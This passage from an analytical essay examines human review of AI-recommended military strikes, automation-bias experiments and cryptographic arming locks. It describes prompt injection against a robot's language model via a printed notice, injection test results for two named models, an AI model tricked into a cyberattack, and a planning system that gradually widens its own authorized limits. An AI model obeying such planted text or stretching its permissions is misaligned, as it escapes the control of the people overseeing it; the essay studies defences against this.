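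The total number of people who reviewed these targets isn't public, but according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If *r* reviewers each work *h* hours on *n* targets, the time available for each target is 60*rh*/*n* minutes. The table assumes that everyone works a 12-hour day, takes no breaks and looks at every target once.

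| Targets in a day | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 minutes 12 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 9 seconds |

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because staff can review targets before the day of a strike. With five days to prepare, a single reviewer would have had 3 minutes 36 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets. That might be enough time to notice a soccer pitch in an image already on the screen, but not to search several databases or ask another agency why a file is ten years old.

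Pace was also an issue at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The title uses "authenticate" in the everyday sense of making sure something is right. Checking codes is not a bottleneck, because a computer can verify thousands in a second.

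Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in November that the time for reviewing intelligence was so short that mistakes were inevitable, and that a design flaw in software doing so much of the work could have outsized effects. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor the same month that the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards, which concerned him more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features to prevent civilian harm. Nobody ordered such a review after Minab, and without one Central Command would find it harder to know whether the same fault affected other targets.

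The Pentagon presents the speed as a benefit to decision-makers. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) wrote that Maven's engineers had worked alongside its users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". This is plausible when the software saves analysts hours of copying between programs and they spend that time on harder questions. At Central Command, however, the time saved seems to have gone largely to striking more targets. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

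A person holding the key to a code lock would face the same queue. At 1,000 targets a day, one person working around the clock would have 86 seconds to consider each code, and would be under pressure to approve them in batches. One message could unlock a group of missiles, as it can with the nuclear locks that accept several codes. Giving the key to software would clear the queue, but it would also remove the last person who could refuse to unlock the missiles.

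By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". A commander who runs out of targets has a reason to ask whether more strikes would achieve anything. A tool that can offer new targets within seconds makes it easy to skip that question. If its designers judge the tool by how many options it produces, it may gradually fill the list with less important sites and older target files.

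## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

A key holder who enters a code for a strike has formed an intent only if they judged the order first. If they approve whatever the staff system recommends, their approval adds a delay but no judgment. Researchers have tested how often people judge for themselves after seeing a machine's answer.

People can err through automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it deserves to be followed. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated systems of Patriot air-defense missiles, and a habit of leaving those systems on their automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the American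 warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

A reviewer who rejects every recommendation shows no automation bias but is useless, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to count both the errors a person catches and the correct output they leave alone.

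### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They chose a task that relatively junior personnel would do in a real force, and saw no reason to expect the public to do it differently.

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, and practiced five times with feedback.
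2. In each of ten real rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with partly or completely hidden features.
3. A "team member" then recommended an answer. The researchers varied whether this was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right. In a ninth condition, no advice came.
4. Participants who had received advice could keep their answer or change it.

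They changed it in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their score on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The differences are fairly small, and few people were near the top of the index. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

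Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an aid that has supposedly been tested extensively.

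The 23 percent also understates the advice's influence. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted the participant in only about half the rounds. If people changed their answer only when contradicted, they switched to the machine's answer in about 46 percent of disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the machine already agreed.

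### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to adopt the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group. The cadets also paid more attention to the aid's record, changing their answer nearly twice as often for a well-tested aid as for one still in testing.

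The public was therefore a poor stand-in for future officers. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public, although the gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

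Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The published counts suggest that this figure treats some cadets who agreed with the advice as averse to it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, one would expect about 524 trials with such advice, and the analysis has 516. It therefore seems to include the rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

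A much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), did find aversion. Researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

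The result is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But comparing how people respond to analysts and to software can't show how many bad targets they catch. Someone who approves 90 percent of the bad targets that analysts propose and 80 percent of those that software proposes is averse to algorithms but still a poor safeguard.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Australian officer cadets watched video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. An AI label on the screen was right, wrong or absent. The labels made no significant difference in a first round with 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred it for another 27 cadets, and again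 found no significant effect. Those samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The cadets ignored the label but still made mistakes. In the researchers' model, cadets judging a wrongly labeled person in military clothing had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance if they held an oddly shaped camera. Cadets usually felt sure of their decisions even when wrong.

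In a Belgian experiment, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that AI behavior influenced their choices and that they felt less responsible when working with either of two AI systems. A key holder who feels less responsible for a strike may also see less reason to open the target file.

The participants at West Point and in the Australian and Belgian experiments were all cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to the people who would hold a key. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, and left humans some control. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who wants human control may still fail to notice that a target is wrong.

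### Experts with a wrong answer in front of them

Medical experiments are a harsher test because the participants are qualified and the researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

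| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in judgments about teaching. When an AI label was wrong, experienced tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time, and participants recruited online were wrong 75.5 percent of the time.

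These rates are far above those in the aircraft experiment, but the measures differ. The radiologists' and tutors' figures include people who would have been wrong anyway, while the aircraft figures count only people who changed their answer. The aircraft participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone reading a recommended strike usually has no earlier answer to defend.

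### Ninety-seven percent approval

Programmers who use AI coding agents regularly approve machine requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

Most requests may be sound, in which case a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that nobody reads the requests. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 requests are bad. All three reviewers in this table approve 97 percent of requests.

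| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad request | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 1 | 29 | 29 |

Researchers can tell these reviewers apart only if they know which requests were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

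If reviewers of strike orders did no better, and 30 of every 1,000 orders were bad, they would approve 26 of the bad ones. Even if they approved every good order, the share of bad orders would fall only from 3 percent of those reviewed to 2.6 percent of those approved, so a code entered after such a review would be almost no evidence that the order was good.

Approving a coding request is different from approving a strike order. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it announced in the same article that an automatic check would replace most permission requests by default. Its users do reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people look harder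 at an occasional, readable proposal than at a command that follows dozens of others.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have refused about 16 if the two had failed independently, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

This doesn't settle whether software should take over approvals. Anthropic reported in its earlier article that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's authorization. The company also wrote that the check was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

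### What helps a reviewer catch a bad recommendation

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI, through explanations or a statement of how certain it is.

Explanations have a mixed record at best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *AI Knows Best?*, one form of explanation increased reliance on wrong labels, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. The Israeli study is more favorable. According to its abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But if added detail makes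 soldiers more willing to approve strikes that software recommends, it helps only when the software is right.

Whether the reviewer can check the machine's reason seems to matter most. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review concluding that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently. If a staff system justifies a target by reporting 94 percent confidence that the site is a radar, the key holder has little way to check that number. The key holder could check the reason if the system instead pointed to an antenna in the corner of that morning's satellite image.

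Anthropic's engineers built a more independent automatic check. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed action but none of the agent's commentary, so the commentary can't lead it to a bad decision. When the engineers included that commentary and the results of earlier commands, the check became worse at spotting actions that went too far. A human reviewer might react differently, but a commander could still decide from the image and coordinates before reading the staff system's argument.

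There is less direct evidence on the effect of time. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often, but these rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Extra time might also help little if reviewers lack the evidence they need. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. One kind of help based on the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but did not raise it significantly when the model was wrong. Detection fell during Anthropic's sessions, which suggests using time differently, by giving each reviewer fewer requests.

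Seeded errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's study, measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. The study didn't test whether they also improve detection. A headquarters could mix false orders that can't arm anything into a key holder's queue. With 50 of them, it could estimate a detection rate near 50 percent to within about 14 percentage points. It would also have to count how many sound orders the key holder refused. The false orders should resemble real mistakes, such as the outdated label behind the Minab strike, because a reviewer who learns to recognize clumsy fakes may still miss a plausible error.

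### From the laboratory to a command post

The machines in these experiments were wrong unusually often. About half the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists. A staff system that made so many mistakes probably wouldn't stay in use for long. But people may scrutinize a more accurate system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore overestimate how well commanders would catch a machine's mistakes.

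These experiments may understate how motivated real operators are to be careful. A volunteer who misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the AI when the collateral damage would be high. Medicine offers some support too. In a randomized trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable sign that doctors had copied the AI's assessments into their notes, though this doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they would have noticed.

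Evidence from actual targeting is thin and disputed. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security, cites reports that many Israeli operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

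These military experiments differ most from a command post in what the reviewer sees. Each experiment gave participants a particular case to decide, but in a command post, software may already have chosen which cases arrive. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts a commander who sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one on a machine's advice with a workflow that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Kahn and colleagues' experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A key holder who checks every order carefully can still make this mistake, because the absence of a warning doesn't show whether the machine missed a problem or there was none.

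The participants in these studies also made decisions only for themselves, whereas a key holder works for someone, perhaps the commander who wants the strike. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Under such a procedure, an officer could doubt a recommendation but still follow the rules and enter the code.

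## Locks that sign the limits of a mission

People who have already approved fifty requests miss most of the bad ones that follow, so engineers have looked for a lock that depends less on the approver's attention. The main proposal is to have the key holder sign a message that authorizes weapon 4471 to arm and lists limits, such as the target, the area and the time. A separate mechanism then compares each later action with those limits. A signed scope is a set of limits that a signature covers and a machine checks.

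An ordinary code lock stops people who lack the code. A signed scope can also restrain a system that has a valid order, because the order authorizes only a few things. The system can request something else, but the lock rejects the request until someone who holds the key signs a new order.

### A robot that reads a notice

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents a detailed design of this kind for robots run by language models. It starts with the example of a hospital robot that has to carry medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as an instruction and plans a route to Station 103. A safety system that checks for collisions and excessive speed finds nothing wrong with the route. The notice may be true,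 but nobody with authority has changed the destination.

The design treats the language model as a source of suggestions that has no authority of its own. A mission goes through these steps:

1. The operator describes the task in ordinary words, and a program turns the description into a structured mission. A language model may help with this.
2. The program checks that nothing important is missing or ambiguous. It won't accept "the office" until the operator has said which office.
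3. The operator reads the structured mission and confirms it, and the operator's key signs it.
4. The language model sees the task and the robot's observations, and proposes actions.
5. Another program translates each proposed action into a standard form, and two gates check it.

The signature covers 13 fields, which include the robot's identity, the person who issued the mission, and the allowed actions, objects and places. Other fields set numerical limits, such as maximum speed or force, and conditions, such as allowing the robot to return to base only when its battery is low. An expiry time and a single-use number prevent anyone from reusing the mission. Because the signature covers the robot's identity, an order for a small delivery robot won't work on a stronger machine that accepts the same commands.

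### Two gates and a label

The first gate checks authorization. It compares the proposed action with every signed limit and refuses if any comparison fails. The second gate checks physical safety and ignores who ordered what. If a is the proposed action, G_A the authorization gate and G_S the safety gate, the rule is

> Execute(a) = G_A(a) AND G_S(a)

If either gate blocks an action, the other cannot override it. The same rule would apply to a weapon with both a signed scope and an ordinary safe-and-arm device, because the fuze can detect whether a launch is real but not whether it is the launch the commander signed.

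Riskier actions need more signatures. A trip down a public corridor needs only one operator's signature, while entering a restricted room may also require a supervisor's, and hazardous material may require signatures from a set number of approvers in a larger group. The language model can't avoid the extra signatures by describing an action as routine, because the gate classifies the action from its standard form.

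The robot's software also labels each piece of information with its source: the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, a microphone, a retrieved document, the robot's memory or the language model. Each signed field has a list of sources that may change it. The robot can learn from camera text that a door is shut, but changing the destination requires an operator or supervisor to sign a new version of the mission. The labels do not show whether the information is true.

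On a weapon, the same rule would stop a staff system from acting on a message that the radar has moved to the next hill, whether the message was planted or true. Someone would have to look at the report and sign again, and by then the radar might have moved once more. That delay is reasonable for a strike on a building, but it would be hard to accept in defense against incoming missiles.

### The tests

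Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorized but physically harmless actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. The safety gate alone let all eleven unauthorized actions through. Using both gates blocked all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate actions.

They then tried to mislead two language models by placing false instructions in what the robot would read or hear. The wording was fixed in advance in half of the trials, while in the rest another model revised it based on how the tested model had responded.

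| Language model | Wording of the false instruction | Model proposed an unauthorized action | Gate refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 trials | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the gate compares values in a list, and a program that does this correctly will do so every time. The difference between the models is more useful. Both are small and well behind the best current ones, but one followed the fixed instructions in 18 percent of trials and the other in 83 percent. An armed force that relied on a model's judgment would have to test every new model, whereas the gate worked the same way with both.

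There is little evidence that the gate lets legitimate work through. A gate that refused one legitimate action in three would still have about a 6 percent chance of letting all seven through. The tests also covered only lists of proposed actions, with no real or simulated robot, so they could not reveal errors in how a listed action turns into movement.

The gate once accepted an action that it should have refused. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition, so the gate let the robot return even though its battery wasn't low. Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and ran the same action again, and the gate refused it. The gate's perfect score therefore depends on the mission including the right limits, because nothing in the design can supply a missing one.

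They acknowledge that a signature "does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written." Their main theorem shows that an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorized action past the gate is no larger than the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same digital fingerprint, both of which are negligible. But the theorem assumes that the gate checks the limits correctly, and it doesn't cover a wrong mission, a faulty translation of an action or an error in the robot's position. If the robot is in Room 103 but its navigation reports Room 101, the gate will approve an action in the wrong room.

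### Proving that a request fits the policy

In AuthGuard-R, the gate has access to the whole mission. This is a problem if the gate is inside a weapon that an enemy might capture, or belongs to an ally who shouldn't learn everything behind the order. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this problem by letting the recipient verify that a statement is true without revealing the private information that makes it true.

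Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype in which an AI agent proves that its plan satisfies a policy. The agent publishes an identifier and a fingerprint of the plan, and keeps the plan itself private. Its proof has to establish that three conditions hold:

- The agent knows the secret behind its identifier.
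- The private plan matches the published fingerprint.
- The plan and the agent's private attributes, such as its clearances, satisfy the policy built into the proof system.

A gateway checks the proof, and that the request is recent and nobody has used its number before. If the agent changes the plan, its fingerprint changes and the old proof no longer works.

Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, making a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking one took 309, including the time to start the software. The proof was 805 bytes long. The combined delay of two-thirds of a second hardly matters for a strike order that a crew waits minutes to receive. However, the test covered only one small policy, and proofs take longer to make as the policy becomes more complicated.

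The prototype doesn't tie the proof to the circumstances of the request, as the full model does. The gateway must also be honest, because a dishonest one could accept the same proof twice. No outside expert has audited the circuit that encodes the policy, and a correct proof about a badly written policy authorizes the wrong actions. None of the three conditions requires anyone else to vouch for the agent's private attributes, so an agent free to choose them could presumably choose ones that pass.

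The largest gap is that an agent can prove that one plan is allowed and then carry out another. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that no proof of this type can prevent that, because the agent makes the proof before it acts. An arming lock is better placed than their gateway to detect the change, because it sits on the weapon and could compare the approved coordinates with those in the guidance unit. But the lock would then need access to the coordinates, so only the policy and the reasons for the order could stay secret.

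Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also warn against reading the proof as evidence of what the agent intends. The proof shows only that the agent committed to a request, just as a commander's signature shows only that the commander did.

### Permission outside the model

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, made the military case for such locks in a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. The essay describes a cyberattack on about thirty organizations in which a state-linked group got an AI model to do most of the work by presenting it as an authorized defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that a safeguard inside the model shares the model's blind spots, so the binding check should be outside it, preferably in hardware the model doesn't control.

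Oktenli's second requirement is that the system do nothing by default. Before a grave action, it would wait for a fixed time and abort if authorization didn't arrive. At the pace of the first day in Iran, with one target every 86 seconds, a supervisor would sometimes miss a request. The system would then abort the strike, whereas one that goes ahead unless someone objects would carry it out. The rule doesn't help if the supervisor approves everything to clear the queue.

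A drone's freedom to act would depend on the stakes. It could move or collect more images on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. The operator would see four possible outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

Oktenli also notes that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that a control which examines each step alone will miss it. The essay's remedies don't really solve this. A staff system whose targets drift from radars to power lines to a town's substation would ask for approval each time, and each strike would have its own properly signed limits. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design for software agents with a modest safeguard suited to this problem, a cap on the number of signatures per session. The component that enforces the cap also checks each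 request against a list of permitted tools that the operator registered and the agent can't supply. The cap wouldn't detect the drift, but it would require someone to renew the permission.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 paper by lawyers and engineers (Blycha, Myint and colleagues), explains how a mission plan could carry such limits. Its invented example is a search-and-rescue drone flying through mountains where it is likely to lose contact. A planner attaches machine-readable rules to the ordinary operation order, and the officer signs them on approval. A chip in the drone tests every maneuver against the rules, with or without a radio link. If the drone stays out of contact, its authority ends at the limits in the plan. The weakness is that a recall can't reach the drone until the link returns, so the planner has to choose limits that would still be acceptable if nobody could change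 them.

Blycha and colleagues suggest two further checks for armed systems, although they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. For some kinds of attack, several officers would run separate checks, which would all have to agree. The system would also refuse intelligence whose fingerprint or recorded origin fails verification, which would expose a forged target file. The file on the Minab school should have been corrected, but it would presumably have passed because it was a genuine, unaltered record from the right agency.

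The check could eventually move into the AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices for data center chips and suggests that engineers might adapt them for military drones. It adds that if a country's armed forces consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. Hardware limits might then help keep the forces under civilian command.

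### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A signed scope can expire or stop being justified while a weapon is in flight. In a second essay for the Modern War Institute, published in August, Oktenli considers a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The commander has approved the kinds of attack it may make. Then the enemy jams its radio and satellite navigation, and its software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. A few seconds later, the munition receives one good position reading. If the software simply reverses its earlier decision, that single reading could restore the munition's permission to attack.

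Oktenli's rule is that a system should lose permission immediately and regain it slowly. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the munition takes one reading a second, and that during jamming one reading in ten looks good by chance. If one good reading restores permission, the munition gets it back after 10 seconds on average. If it needs five good readings in a row, the average wait is

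> (1 − 0.1⁵) / (0.9 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 111,000 seconds

or about 31 hours. When the jamming really stops, the stricter rule costs just five seconds. It also prevents what Oktenli calls permission flapping, in which a system near the threshold keeps switching between being allowed to attack and not.

The calculation assumes that good readings come by chance. An enemy who understood the rule could switch the jammer off for five seconds and feed the munition a false position. Oktenli therefore suggests that recovery might also require a second, independent source or a new decision by the operator. He also wants testers to attack the recovery rule as hard as they attack the sensors.

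A restored permission should also be tied to the evidence used to grant it, so that it lapses if the sensor image, software version, navigation fix or target track changes before the attack. This goes further than an expiry time. If the munition loses the target's track at 0500, an order tied to that track ends then, even if it would otherwise have been valid until 0600.

An enemy could exploit this by jamming all the time, which would turn the jammed area into a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving full permission in place "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The munition could still navigate, watch, relay data or fly home, and could still attack some targets if several independent sensors on board agreed. This is a good argument against ignoring the jamming, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because some legitimate targets would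 survive, and a commander whose troops are under fire from one of them may want the rule switched off.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that each civilian robot earn permission separately for each kind of task at each site. For a fairly independent robot in a care institution, they suggest at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or at most one intervention in the first 400. This threshold is weaker than it sounds, because a robot that needs help three times as often as the rule allows would still have about a one in five chance of meeting it after 400 hours. If a robot later fails its conditions, it automatically drops one level of autonomy.

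Experience in one setting doesn't count toward permission to act in a less controlled one. In the military equivalent, a targeting system's good record against radars in the desert would have no bearing on what it may do in a town.

### One strike order, field by field

Suppose the commander in the radar example signs an order with five limits. The bomb may strike only the radar's coordinates, must land within 150 meters of them, and can't arm after 0600. The order covers only weapon 4471, a 500-pound bomb, and is based on version 12 of the target folder. The lock checks each limit before the bomb arms.

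| Signed field | What the lock compares | Error it catches | Error it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Signed coordinates and those in the guidance unit | A person or program loads a different aimpoint after the signature | The coordinates were wrong when the commander signed, or the building is now a school |
| Area | Predicted point of impact and the 150-meter circle | A fault or a late change of route would send the bomb into the next village | A clinic stands inside the circle, or false signals mislead the bomb about its position |
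| Expiry | A trusted clock and 0600 | The crew tries to use yesterday's order | The radar drove away at 0400 |
| Weapon | The bomb's own number and type and those in the order | The crew loads a 2,000-pound bomb, or reuses the order for a second strike | The planners underestimated what a 500-pound bomb would do to the house next door |
| Evidence version | Version 12 and the latest version number from headquarters | An analyst corrects the folder after the signature | Version 12 is the latest version and is ten years out of date |

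The lock catches an error only when someone tries to do something that differs from the order, so it misses errors that were already in the order or that arise in the world outside it.

The area field adds little for a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates, but it matters a great deal for a loitering munition that picks its own point of attack. The right size is hard to choose because a small circle may rule out a legitimate attack on a launcher that has moved across the road, while a large one includes neighboring buildings. The school in Minab was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so a 150-meter circle around a military target near the fence could easily have included it.

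The evidence version is the most useful addition because it connects the order to the reasons for it. If an analyst discovered at 0500 that the site is a school, an ordinary code would still work at 0530. With this field, the correction changes the folder's version number, and the lock will not arm the bomb until someone signs again.

But the correction has to reach the folder. The analyst's 2019 note on the Minab school reportedly never reached it, so the folder's version number would have stayed the same, and the lock would have armed the missile.

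The lock also has to receive the latest version number. If the aircraft is out of contact, the designer must choose whether the lock blocks arming or accepts an old number, and Oktenli's default would be to block it. Target folders also change for trivial reasons. If every corrected spelling cancels an order, officers will have to keep signing the same orders again, and will soon do it without looking. A better design would fingerprint only the facts on which the decision rests, such as the identity of the site and the date of the latest image, though someone would have to decide in advance which facts those are.

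The five fields aren't independent safeguards, because the coordinates, the circle and the choice of bomb all come from the target folder. One wrong label can therefore get past every check in the table.

### When a staff system writes the limits

The commander probably wouldn't write these fields by hand. AuthGuard-R already lets a language model propose them, and armies have begun to draft orders in a similar way. An officer writing for the Modern War Institute describes a brigade staff that talked through a complex defensive operation for twenty minutes while a program transcribed them. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had produced a first draft of the operations order.

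The officers in that room could check the draft against what they had just said. A commander who receives a nominated target with its limits already filled in can see that the circle extends 150 meters from the aimpoint, but would need the map and the target folder to tell whether it should extend only 80.

The area may be a particularly bad field to leave to a language model. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, as saying that such models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is one officer's experience, and newer models may do better. A conventional mapping program could instead draw the circle and list the buildings inside it, so the language model would have fewer chances to make mistakes.

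In November, *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (Oktenli, 2026) turned to staff software, beginning with a brigade that hears its supply route may be impassable. A planning system could respond to such a report by widening the permitted area in the next order. It might also detect that wider limits lead to fewer refusals at the lock and fewer complaints from crews. If it added 5 percent to the radius each time, a 150-meter circle would reach 312 meters after 15 orders and cover more than four times the original area. Each order would look much like the one before, an officer would sign it, and the lock would enforce the newest limit.

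One remedy is a limit that the staff system can't set or change. A different headquarters could sign a standing rule that no circle may exceed 200 meters, and the lock would check every order against it. In the same example, the sixth increase would bring the radius to 201 meters, and the lock would refuse the order. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest the general form of this rule for agents that delegate to one another: each may pass on no more permissions than it has.

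A ceiling limits the size of a mistake but doesn't ensure that the circle is in the right place. If the staff system centers a 150-meter circle on a school that its database lists as a barracks, and an officer confirms it, the lock will allow the authorized bomb to hit the school until the order expires.

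## Rules that require human judgment and what would prove compliance

An arming lock can enforce the limits an officer signed, but it can't verify that the officer considered them. American policy, several bills in Congress and the public statements of the nuclear powers call for human judgment, responsibility or control over weapons, but few specify what evidence would show compliance. A log of arming codes shows only that someone or something used a particular credential at a particular time, though it is tempting to use as evidence because it is precise and hard to forge.

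### "Appropriate levels"

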